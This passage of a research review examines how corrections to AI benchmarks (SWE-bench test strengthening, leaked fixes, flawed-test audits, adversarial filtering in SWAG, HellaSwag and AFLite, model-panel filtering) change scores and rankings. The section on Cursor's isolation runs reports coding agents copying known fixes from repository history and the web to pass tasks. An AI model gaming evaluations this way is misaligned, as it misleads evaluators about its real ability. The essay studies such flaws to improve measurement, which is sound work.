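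Scores fell only slightly, by an average of 1.3 percentage points on Lite (176 patches, or four per entry) and about 0.75 points on Verified. The reordering was also smaller than the share of changed ranks suggests. On Lite, the top six kept their places and no entry moved more than three. Between the two published lists, 12 of the 946 pairs of entries changed order, for a Kendall's tau of 0.97. On Verified, Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of another agent, devlo, with 54.2%. The two tied at 53.6% after Amazon's agent lost seven accepted patches and devlo lost three.

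UTBoost could examine only tasks that at least one agent had already solved, because it compares an accepted patch with the developers' fix. It also depended on GPT-4o generating a test that exposed the difference between them. The 169 patches it found are therefore a minimum.

### SWE-ABS: tests written to catch wrong fixes

A second group, also led by Boxi Yu, made a much larger correction in *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026). They had GPT-5 write new tests for Verified and re-scored the 30 leading systems on the leaderboard at the end of 2025.

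GPT-5 first used the issue, the developers' fix and the existing tests to write additional tests for unusual inputs. A program then traced which nearby lines the fix could affect, and GPT-5 added tests for any that no test had run yet.

A test can run a line of code without detecting a mistake in it, so in the next stage GPT-5 writes a "mutant", a wrong version of the fix that still passes the existing tests, and then writes a test that the mutant fails. One task concerns an astronomy file format in which "NO" marks a missing value. The issue asks for the program to ignore capitalization. A mutant that accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No" passed the existing tests because none of them included "No".

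The new tests rejected at least one previously accepted patch in 251 of the 500 tasks. They rejected 2,184 of 11,041 accepted patches, or 19.8%, and the average score fell by 14.56 points. The table shows the original top five, with each system's place among the 30 in brackets.

| System | Original tests | UTBoost tests | SWE-ABS tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAE + Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% (1) | 77.8% (1) | 62.2% (5) |
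| live-SWE-agent + Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% (2) | 76.8% (2) | 65.4% (1) |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% (3) | 75.6% (5) | 61.2% (8) |
| EPAM AI/Run + Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% (4) | 76.2% (3) | 63.8% (3) |
| ACoder | 76.4% (5) | 75.8% (4) | 61.8% (6) |

Some lower-ranked systems moved more places. Sonar's agent rose from eighth place to second, while an earlier version of TRAE fell from seventh to eighteenth.

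Most of the drop came from the simplest step, the first batch of tests from GPT-5, which lowered the average score by 10.34 points. Tracing the affected lines lowered it by about one more point, and the mutants by just over three more. UTBoost's tests, generated with GPT-4o, lowered the average for the same 30 systems by only 0.70 points. GPT-5 is a much stronger model, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the method.

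Yu, Cao and colleagues compare the rankings of 30 systems before and after the new tests. They report a Spearman's rho of 0.82 in their main results but 0.79 in an appendix that explains the calculation, although the systems and tests are the same. Recalculating rho from the scores in their full table gives 0.82, so 0.79 is probably left over from an earlier version. In the published order, 77 of the 435 pairs of systems changed places, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.65.

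All 30 systems changed rank, but UTBoost's tests also changed the rank of 24 of them, even though the rankings before and after had a rho of 0.98. The number of systems that change rank is therefore a poor measure of how much a leaderboard has changed.

The ranking was easy to change because the 30 systems started within 8.4 points of each other and lost between 10.6 and 18.4 points. Some of the variation in losses is probably due to chance. If the new tests had rejected a random fifth of each system's accepted patches, the losses would have had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, compared with the actual 2.0. The tests seem to have affected some systems more than others, but chance could explain much of the reordering, including changes among the leading systems, which were close to a statistical tie.

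Yu, Cao and colleagues also re-scored a separate leaderboard of 29 models that all use the same simple agent. Every model that had scored above 50% lost between 13 and 19 points. Even so, 17 of the 29 kept their places, including the leader, and tau was 0.95. The original scores on this leaderboard ranged from 8% to 74.4%, so losses of similar size had much less effect on the order.

### Do the new tests reject correct patches?

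Stricter tests lower scores both when they reject wrong patches and when they reject correct patches that differ from the developers' fix. A model that sees this fix while writing tests can easily copy its incidental details into the tests.

Yu, Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 review its own tests for such details, for example a requirement that an error message match word for word. If a test rejected a mutant that had been judged correct, a model rewrote the test to be less specific. Three language models voted on which mutants were correct, and their verdicts matched a human's in 98 of 100 sampled cases.

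These checks are weaker than they might seem, because a correct mutant can be almost identical to the original fix. The example that Yu, Cao and colleagues show differs only by omitting a comment. Tests that accept it might still reject a correct fix that solves the problem in another way.

The most useful check was a manual inspection of all 500 tasks, which found overly specific tests in 53. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in pytest, a tool for running tests, that occurred when it tried to display certain values. The developers' fix happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and the new tests required this limit although the issue did not. Yu, Cao and colleagues corrected the tests for all 53 tasks before calculating their final results.

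They describe the 53 tasks as a "false-negative rate" of 10.6%, but this is the share of tasks that had a faulty test before the correction, not the share of the 2,184 rejected patches that were correct. They also sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete. None of their categories was for correct patches, so the share of correct patches can't be estimated from this sample either.

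When they left the 53 tasks out of the correction, the number of rejected patches fell from 2,184 to 1,683, so about a tenth of the tasks accounted for 23% of the rejections, even after the repair. Those tasks may really have many wrong patches, or some of their tests may still be too strict. The main finding doesn't depend on them, since the average score still fell by 11.22 points without them, and rho was 0.86.

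People can also disagree about which patches are wrong. The leading example in *SWE-ABS* is a Django task about passing a database password to another program. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but 25 agent patches do not, so they fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. A careful programmer might well have allowed for this, but the issue, as Yu, Cao and colleagues summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords.

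The size of the score drop also depends on which model writes the tests. On a sample of 50 tasks, tests from GPT-5 lowered the average score by 19.4 points and tests from GLM-4.7 lowered it by 15.9, although each set rejected patches in 31 tasks.

A stronger check would be to give rejected patches to developers who haven't seen the tests. A related study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), reports that project maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the original tests, after an adjustment for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. The patches came from agents of mid-2024 to late 2025. This suggests that projects need much more from a patch than passing the tests. But maintainers also turn down code that works, for example because it is hard to read, so the result doesn't show that half of the patches were wrong. The agents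 also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would.

### Fixes in the repository's history

A project's repository contains its current code and a record of past changes. SWE-bench asks agents to fix bugs that developers have already fixed. The repositories given to agents still included changes made after the bug was reported, including the fix itself, so an agent could search the record and copy the answer.

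The fix stored in the repository is the answer itself, whereas the cues in the earlier cases, such as the word "not", only made an answer somewhat more likely to be right. A model can use the stored fix without training on the benchmark if it is skilled enough to find it.

The maintainers have since removed the later history from agents' working environments, with further clean-up in early 2026. There seem to be no published before-and-after scores for the official leaderboard. A post on the benchmark's website, SWE-bench (2025), describes a script that compares submissions with the developers' fixes and treats a high share of exact matches as suspicious. However, an agent may match a short fix without finding it in the repository, either by solving the problem in the obvious way or by remembering the fix from training.

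The best before-and-after figures come from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the company ran models in 2026 with their usual access, then with no repository history and almost no internet. Cursor sells one of the models it tested, Composer 2.5, and it used copies of the benchmarks that predated the maintainers' repair.

These runs used two benchmarks related to Verified. One of them, SWE-bench Multilingual, covers several programming languages. The table shows six of the 18 configurations that Cursor ran on it. The words in brackets after the model names are effort settings. Anthropic makes the Opus models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

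| Model | Usual access | Strict isolation | Place before | Place after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 8 | 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Tau for all 18 configurations is 0.61. Among the top seven, only the fourth and fifth switched places. Most of the changes in rank were among configurations that had scored within a few points of each other. The older Opus 4.6 rose seven places because its score barely fell.

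Cursor's own model fell to last place, which makes the result more believable. But Cursor also has a commercial interest in the result, because Jain recommends private benchmarks and gives Cursor's own as an example.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to Verified, strict isolation lowered Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0% and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. A model used to audit 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on Pro classified 57% as finding the fix on the public web and 9% as finding it in the repository's history. By this count, removing only the history would leave the more common source of fixes available to Opus 4.8.

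The audit also classified 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs as having retrieved the fix. If the model could solve none of those tasks on its own, its score under isolation would have been about 32%. It scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of them without retrieving the fix. The share of copied answers therefore greatly overstates how much copying raised the score.

The drop under isolation isn't an exact measure of copying either. The strict setup also takes away most of an agent's access to online documentation, and reading documentation is a normal part of programming. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the instructions. Models looked for existing fixes more often when told to work without stopping.

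### Tests that reject correct patches

The tests can also be too strict, and fixing this should raise scores. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 Verified tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One task, from the code checker Pylint, is to improve diagrams of a program's structure. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the developers happened to create but which isn't in the task description. A patch without a function of that name fails before the tests examine the diagrams. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things outside the task description. For example, one change to the mathematics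 library SymPy resolved three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI selected, which a strong model often failed. It corresponds to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, or 16%. If nobody could solve those tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Some models could pass such tests anyway because their training data included the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Its written reasoning for one of these tasks included a setting that the issue did not require but that a later version of Django introduced. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for certain tasks.

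*The SWE-Bench Illusion* provides similar evidence from a partial-input test. Given only the text of an issue, without the code, leading models named the file that needed changing with up to 76% accuracy. Issues often contain hints about where the fault is, so memory doesn't explain all of this accuracy, but a model that had never encountered the project would presumably do worse.

Overly strict tests can therefore distort a ranking when some models have memorized the original fixes. A model that solves the Pylint task independently will probably fail, while one that has memorized the developers' function name can pass. OpenAI did not publish a leaderboard without the flawed tasks, so its audit doesn't show how much the order would change.

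Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of audit and did look at scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, they had an agent inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. In its basic mode, the agent reads the instructions, the tests and the setup. In a more thorough mode, it also reads recorded attempts at the task. It reports each fault with evidence and a severity rating. In the basic mode, the agent reported a major fault in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of coding tasks.

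Removing the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and shifted model rankings. Average performance rose because models failed the flagged tasks more often than the others. That could happen because the tasks were unfair or because the auditing agent tended to blame the task whenever it saw a failed attempt. Wang and colleagues therefore had people check 25 of the major faults reported for Verified, and they confirmed 92% under a strict standard. The agent had also flagged the Pylint and SymPy tasks without seeing OpenAI's report.

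The agent may not find the same faulty tasks when it has different evidence. Across the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, the basic mode flagged only about half of the major faults that the thorough mode found. A corrected subset would therefore depend considerably on which mode was used to list the faulty tasks.

These findings are consistent with *SWE-ABS*, because the tests for one task can require a specific function name and still pass a function that gives wrong results. But they make it risky to correct only one kind of fault. If a task already rejects good patches, adding tests won't make it accept them, and removing strict tests won't exclude the bad patches that pass weak ones.

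### Where SWE-bench stands

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI withdrew the recommendation on July 8 after a similar audit of Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. The tests were again too weak in some tasks and too strict in others. Weak tests were the reviewers' most common objection for 9.4% of all the tasks. Some other tasks had descriptions that left out something the tests required.

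*SWE-ABS* also found weak tests in Pro, rejecting patches in 97 of 150 sampled tasks. The sample included only tasks that some agent had solved, so the rate for all of Pro may be lower. The result still shows that making tasks harder does not guarantee better tests.

Models also copied fixes on Pro. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from project histories. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* warns that agents can reach existing fixes unless the tester prevents it.

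The research group Epoch AI now labels Verified "Flawed" but still runs 484 of its tasks, leaving out 16 that do not work reliably on its computers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group's setup blocks the network and deletes all repository history from after the issue. Neither measure removes information a model retained from training. Epoch had previously estimated that 5–10% of the tasks contain errors, lower than the 16% implied by OpenAI's audit.

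The benchmark's maintainers have also tested models with one common agent, because the choice of agent can greatly affect scores. On Pro, the Center for AI Safety found gaps of 4% to 25% between OpenAI models running in the company's own agent software and the same models in a simpler agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, notes that the maintainers ran the current models themselves rather than using results from the companies that make them.

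Wang and colleagues describe the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, a 2025 guide for benchmark builders that experts apply by hand. It covers whether a task requires the intended ability, whether the marking correctly identifies success, and how the benchmark's makers report results. The fixes stored in SWE-bench's repositories are a failure of the first kind, and its weak and overly strict tests are failures of the second. Experts using the checklist would still have to find the individual faults, and the developers who screened Verified in 2024 missed many of them.

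## When a model does the filtering: how a correction can favour some systems

In most of the corrections so far, people decided what to change. In adversarial filtering, the builders of the dataset instead discard whatever a chosen model gets right easily. This can remove cues that nobody has thought of, but it also makes the corrected dataset depend on the choice of model.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

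Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced the method in *SWAG* to build a dataset of 113,000 questions about video captions. A system reads one caption and the start of the next, then picks one of four endings. In one question, a woman sits down at a piano on stage, and in the correct ending she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

The right ending usually came from the video's real next caption. A language model wrote 1,023 candidate wrong endings per item, and the filter chose among them.

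1. **Split.** Divide the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. **Train.** Train a set of classifiers on the 80% to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. **Replace.** In the other 20%, swap wrong endings that the classifiers recognise easily for candidates that they recognise less easily.
4. **Repeat.** Start again with a new split until the classifiers' accuracy stops falling.

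The classifiers looked only at style, such as length and word choice, and their accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Paid workers then removed gibberish and wrong endings that seemed too plausible. People scored 88% on the resulting dataset, and the best systems of the time scored under 60%.

BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) showed in *HellaSwag* that it still scored 74.8% when they hid the context, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. The generated endings evidently differed from real ones in ways that the style classifiers had missed. Using BERT-Large as the filter didn't fix this while the endings came from the old language model, because BERT-Large's accuracy levelled off at around 75%. Its accuracy fell below 30% when the endings came from GPT, a stronger language model.

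HellaSwag therefore used GPT to generate endings and BERT-Large to filter them. People scored 95.6% on its 70,000 items. BERT-Large scored 47.3%, still the best of any model tested, and GPT came second at 41.7%, so the model that does the filtering doesn't always drop in the ranking. But the choice of filter strongly affected BERT-Large's score. On the items taken from how-to articles, before any human checking, it scored 63% when the smaller BERT-Base did the filtering and about 41% when BERT-Large did.

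### The AFLite loop

SWAG's method needs a large supply of generated wrong answers. AFLite, the forerunner of Iterative Bias Pruning, deletes whole items instead, so it also works on a finished dataset. *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced AFLite, and *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) applied it to SNLI as follows.

1. **Represent.** Fine-tune a language model such as RoBERTa on a random tenth of the training data and set that tenth aside. Use the model to turn every other item into a list of numbers.
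2. **Predict.** Train a simple linear classifier on 50,000 random items and let it predict the labels of the rest. Do this 64 times with different random splits.
3. **Score.** Divide each item's correct predictions by all the predictions made for it. An item that the classifiers got right 54 times out of 60 scores 0.9.
4. **Remove.** Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, but none that scores below 0.75.
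5. **Repeat.** Go back to step 2 with the remaining items, and stop when fewer than 10,000 of them reach 0.75.

Filtering with RoBERTa cut the training data from 550,000 items to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also tried two weaker filters, BERT and an older network called ESIM. They trained three systems on each filtered version and tested them on held-out items from the same version.

| | Full SNLI | Random 92,000 | ESIM as filter | BERT as filter | RoBERTa as filter |
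| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESIM+ELMo | 88.7% | 86.0% | 61.5% | 54.2% | 51.9% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 74.7% | 61.8% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 78.9% | 71.4% | 62.6% |
| Human | 88.1% | 88.1% | 82.3% | 80.3% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's score fell by 30 points, and the random-removal control shows that less training data explains only about four of them. The score of a version given only the hypothesis fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, so the filter removed much of the known cue.

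The order of the three systems is the same in every column, but the gaps between them depend on the filter. RoBERTa leads BERT by 1.3 points on the full data, by 9.6 when BERT did the filtering and by 5.6 when RoBERTa did. This is consistent with a filter hurting its own model most, although two systems are weak evidence.

Human accuracy also fell by ten points, so the filter must have removed many items that were simply clear. In one deleted item, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is that a man smiles. The short hypothesis may have been a cue, but the inference is also sound. Le Bras and colleagues accept that losing genuinely easy items may be a limitation of the method.

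### How a filter can separate two equal systems

Suppose systems A and B each answer 75 of 100 questions correctly, though not all the same ones, and neither uses an unintended cue. The filter is an older model related to A, so it tends to answer the same questions correctly as A does. The builders delete the 65 questions that the filter gets right.

| Who answers correctly | Questions | Deleted | Left |
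| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both A and B | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Only A | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Only B | 15 | 3 | 12 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 65 | 35 |

A now gets 13 of 35 right (37%) and B gets 22 (63%). Deleting items at random would have left both near 75%, and filtering with a model related to B instead would have put A ahead by the same margin. Someone who saw only the corrected scores might conclude that A had relied on cues.

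The filter cannot detect why a model got a question right. If A's relative had solved those 12 questions through a cue, deleting them would have been a fair correction, and the table would be the same.

### Eighteen filters on the same four tests

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models, from a tiny one trained on very little text to the largest versions of DeBERTa. They used two inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They used each model in turn as the AFLite filter, deleting items only from the evaluation data, and then tested all 18 fully trained models on the remaining items. They averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

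Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set. After the strongest DeBERTa had filtered it, none scored above 45% (chance is 33%).

The ranking of the models changed from filter to filter, most of all on the two inference datasets. Phang and colleagues suggest that filtered sets may be unreliable for comparing models, or that the remaining items may be so hard that most models are close to guessing. If most models are close to guessing, some changes in rank are unavoidable, since all 18 models score within about ten points of each other and a few lucky answers can move one several places. The ranking was more stable on Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, where most models stayed well above chance.

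Guessing doesn't explain how filtering changed the rank of the filter's own model. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full set with its rank on the set filtered by the same pretrained model. None rose, and almost all fell, often by several places, except the weakest, which was already at the bottom. Noise would have raised some of the models in the middle of the table. The filter and the tested model came from separate training runs, so what they had in common was the pretrained model.

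*HellaSwag*'s result is compatible with this. BERT-Large was far ahead of most of its competitors in 2019, so its score could drop a lot and still be the highest. By contrast, the top six models in Phang and colleagues' study were within 1.2 points of each other on the full MultiNLI set.

The filters also tended to keep items on which people disagree. Five annotators had labelled each MultiNLI item, and their average agreement was 88.5% on the full set but 73.2% on the items that the strongest filter left. Some of these items may be hard, some ambiguous and some mislabelled. Ordinary accuracy treats one label as correct in every case, so the comparison between leading models comes to depend on the most disputed answers. Phang and colleagues suggest that combining several filters might make the ranking more stable, but this wouldn't solve the problem, because every filter they tried tended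 to keep disputed items.

People can also write items specifically to fool a model. In Adversarial NLI, the target was BERT-Large in the first round and RoBERTa-Large in the next two. On the later rounds, most models scored at chance, while RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below it. Phang and colleagues recommend against using the target model to measure how hard such a dataset is.

### When a panel of models votes

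Some newer benchmarks filter with a panel of models instead of a single one. MMLU-Pro removed questions that more than half of eight models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a subset of a programming benchmark, keeps only tasks that fewer than half of its panel solved.

Li (2026) proves in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* that taking part in such a panel can never help a model if the same answers are used for voting and scoring. Suppose a panel of four keeps a question if fewer than two members solve it. A member's answer affects whether the question is kept only when exactly one of the other three has solved it. In that case, a wrong answer keeps the question and counts against the member, while a correct answer removes the question, so the member gets no point for it.

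To measure the cost, compare the panel with one in which an outside model takes the member's seat. Suppose $e$ questions are kept only with the member on the panel, $l$ are kept only with the outsider, and the member's panel keeps $N$ questions in all. If the member scores $s$ on the set that the outsider's panel keeps, then the member's own vote costs it

$$\frac{e\,s + l\,(1-s)}{N},$$

which is never negative. With $N = 100$, $e = 6$, $l = 4$ and $s = 0.5$, the cost is five points, so the member scores 45% instead of 50%.

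Li drew random panels from stored results to estimate how much having a vote actually lowers a model's score. The drop was small for any one member of a large panel. On BigCodeBench, having a vote lowered a model's score by 4.07 points on average in a panel of eight and by 0.39 points in a panel of 96. On MMLU, the older test from which MMLU-Pro took many of its questions, the drop was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64.

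The effect on models from the same family as the voters was weaker. Li compared eight-member panels that had four members from one model family with panels that had only one. Models from that family that had not voted scored 0.66 points lower on questions from the first kind of panel, relative to similar models from outside the family. That is far less than the falls Phang and colleagues found, but eight models shared the influence that a single filter has alone.

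The evidence from MMLU-Pro is mixed. Li had stored MMLU answers for five of the eight models on MMLU-Pro's filtering panel. On the MMLU questions that MMLU-Pro kept, these five scored on average 1.68 points lower than systems of similar overall accuracy. The differences ranged from a loss of 5.36 points for Llama-2-13b to a gain of about one point for Yi-6B. On the actual MMLU-Pro questions, which have more answer options, a similar estimate of the gap was 1.57 points, but 14% of random groups of systems not on the panel showed a gap at least as large.

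The ranking also changed, but mostly in pairs where at least one system was close to guessing on the kept questions. Among the five panel models and 70 uninvolved systems, 261 of 2,775 pairs were in a different order on the kept questions than on all of MMLU, compared with 16 to 39 on random subsets. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than random removal would produce.

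Li then added 79 systems that other developers had built from the panel's models. With these included, 36 reversals were too large to put down to chance, and in every one the system that fell behind was derived from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Llama-2 models had held four of the eight votes. This suggests that the voting may have put their descendants at a disadvantage, but people reviewed the questions after the models had voted, and the published data don't separate the two steps.

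### Should a dataset be free of cues at all?

All these filters assume that there is such a thing as a dataset without unintended cues. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give the strictest definition of one. In a test of language understanding with two possible labels, they require

$$p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$$

for every single feature $x_i$, such as the presence of a word. Any word that predicts the label by itself is an artifact, even if the link is real. "Amazing" does appear more often in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows that the film may have been "amazingly dull" or the praise sarcastic, and reads the rest.

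Nearly every large dataset fails this standard. Gardner and colleagues model a writer who throws away a share $r$ of the items in which a word occurs with the "wrong" label. Among the remaining items that contain the word, $1/(2-r)$ have the other label. If $r$ is 0.2, that is 56% instead of 50%, and collecting more items the same way leaves it at 56%.

More data does make the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues' test compares the observed share $\hat p$ with the expected share $p_0$ over $n$ occurrences:

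$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

SNLI has three labels, so $p_0$ is one third, and with 28,000 words to test, $z$ has to exceed about 5 for a word to be flagged. If a word goes with contradiction 40% of the time, its $z$ is only 0.8 if it occurs 30 times, but about 24 if it occurs 30,000 times. Even "for" and "to" were flagged as signs of a neutral label. A model trained on SNLI had learned such links. Given only one word, it assigned the associated label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the most strongly linked words than for the least linked ones.

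Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that this standard is both too weak and too strong. Schwartz had co-authored *SWAG*. Their first example is a training set of four phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are labelled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so the set passes Gardner and colleagues' test. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it has learned that "very good" is positive, it will get "not very good" wrong.

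The obvious remedy, balancing pairs of words too, would leave nothing to learn from the data in this example, because "very good" and the other three pairs would each appear equally often with both labels. In general, balancing every combination of words up to the length of the longest text removes all the signal. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing removes the cues and keeps the meaning.

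Schwartz and Stanovsky doubt that perfect balance is desirable, because it would remove reasonable defaults from the training data along with the accidents of annotation. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader who is told nothing else should assume so. Schwartz and Stanovsky would rather give models more varied contexts, let them decline to answer when a text is ambiguous, and train them on fewer examples of each task. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which they think models should not use as defaults.

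Much of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues agree that "amazing" is useful to anyone who just wants to sort reviews, and object to it only in a test of understanding. Schwartz and Stanovsky are mainly concerned with training data and recommend building large test sets. With a balanced test set, a model can still learn elsewhere that gifts please people, but it can't score well on that assumption alone. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments work the same way. Such a test doesn't measure whether the model has sensible defaults when the text gives no information.

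Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that adversarially built test sets guarantee that current models do badly but obscure the abilities they are supposed to measure. If the filtering model handles negation well, for example, filtering could remove most of the items about negation, and a new system that can't handle negation would lose almost no points. A high score on the remaining items would then be weak evidence that the system has the full range of ability the test was meant to measure.

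Some evidence supports filtering. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on a filtered third of SNLI and tested it on HANS, a separate test that detects whether models rely on overlapping words. On items where the hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise, the model scored 94%, 46% and 39% on the three parts of the test, compared with 88%, 28% and 22% when trained on the full training data and 57%, 20% and 14% when trained on a random third. Gardner and colleagues find it "somewhat unsatisfying" to delete whole items over a single word, but they found far fewer word cues in a subset of SNLI chosen by another model-based method than in a random subset of the same size.

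The benefit isn't universal. On most of the other inference tests, training on filtered data gave slightly higher scores in some cases and slightly lower scores in others than training on all the data. In image recognition, a network trained on a filtered 40% of the ImageNet photo collection scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photos, against 8.5% for a random 40% and 20.6% for all the data. These results concern what a model learns from filtered training data. They don't show that a filtered test set ranks models fairly, and Phang and colleagues' evidence is strongest on that question.

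*HellaSwag* predicts that every filtered dataset will eventually become too easy, and proposes to keep replacing it, using the best current models as writer and filter each time. Scores reported by Schwartz and Stanovsky support this prediction. The best score on HellaSwag rose from 47% to 93% within about two years, and on WinoGrande from 79% to 90%. But each replacement uses a new filter, which puts a new set of systems at a disadvantage.

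### Cues that lie in the combination

Letting the filter see only part of each item might avoid the bias, but such a filter misses cues that need the whole item, as with VSI-Bench. Deleting a question that a model gets right without the video seems safe, because the model can't have used the ability being tested. But imagine an inference dataset whose annotators happened to mention a colour in both sentences or in neither when the second sentence followed from the first. A filter that saw only one sentence of each pair would miss this cue.

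| Premise mentions a colour | Hypothesis mentions a colour | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Follows |
| Yes | No | Does not follow |
| No | Yes | Does not follow |
| No | No | Follows |

If the four cases are equally common, a model given only the hypothesis or only the premise scores 50%. A program that checks both sentences for colour words scores 100% without understanding either. Schwartz and Stanovsky's four phrases have the same structure, with words in place of sentences.

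Comparing AFLite with their own method, Brown and colleagues point out that AFLite's classifiers usually receive the whole item. AFLite could therefore, in principle, detect the colour rule. But a model given the whole item can also answer correctly without relying on a cue, and the filter will then delete good questions along with bad ones. A blind filter largely avoids that mistake. In Brown and colleagues' method, the benchmark's designer still decides whether to rewrite the flagged questions, vary their answers or keep the questions as they are.

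## Why some rankings survive a correction and others do not

The choice of filter is one reason why a ranking can change after a correction. The seven main cases point to others.

| Benchmark | Cue or flaw | Correction | Change in scores | Change in order | Submitted systems re-scored? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument reasoning | "Not" and other words in the warrants | Mirrored items | GIST fell from 71.2% to 50.0% | τ = −0.47 for six systems, mostly noise | No; researchers re-ran six of 21 |
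| Story Cloze Test | Style of the endings | New endings | cogcomp fell from 77.6% to 60.8% | New leader; τ = 0.8 for five systems | No; researchers retested one of eight teams' systems |
| ASVspoof 2017 | Digital silence in genuine speech | Repaired files | Baseline's error rate fell from 24.77% to 23.44% | Unknown | No |
| WMT 2016–2018 | Source text that was itself a translation | Kept the original half | Best scores fell by 0.1 to 13.4 points | About 5% of pairs, mostly tied ones | Yes |
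| TruthfulQA | Negation and other wording | Kept 476 of 790 pairs | A six-feature classifier fell from 68.9% to 52.2% | τ = 0.83 for 14 models | No; researchers chose 14 models |
| VSI-Bench | Typical sizes and counts | Kept 2,362 of 5,130 questions | Seven models lost 2 to 8 points | τ = 0.81 for seven models | No; researchers chose seven models |
| SWE-bench Verified | Incomplete tests | Stricter tests | Average fell by 14.56 points | τ = 0.65 for 30 systems | Yes |

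Researchers re-scored many submitted systems only at WMT and on SWE-bench, so these two cases provide the best evidence about official rankings. About 5% of system pairs changed order at WMT, compared with 18% among the 30 leading systems on SWE-bench Verified. Two systems change places when the higher-ranked one's score falls further than the other's and the difference between the two drops is larger than its original lead.

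### A simple model of a score

The following model is only an illustration and does not describe any real benchmark. Suppose a system solves a share $a$ of the items on merit. A share $p$ of the remaining items contain a cue, and the system gets a share $u$ of those right by using it. Its score is

$$S = a + (1-a)pu.$$

A perfect correction would remove the cue and leave the system with a score of $a$.

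If systems A and B use the cue equally well, the gap between their scores is

$$S_A - S_B = (1-pu)(a_A - a_B).$$

As long as $pu$ is below 1, the better system stays ahead, but by less than it should. If B uses the cue much better than A, B can overtake A. Here are both cases with $p = 0.5$.

| System | Score on merit | Score if both have $u = 0.9$ | Score if A has $u = 0.2$ and B has $u = 0.9$ |
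| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.725 |

When both systems use the cue well, A's lead shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. When B uses it well but A hardly does, B leads by 8.5 points, and a correction reverses the order. If A's $u$ is 0.2, B overtakes A when B's $u$ exceeds 0.56.

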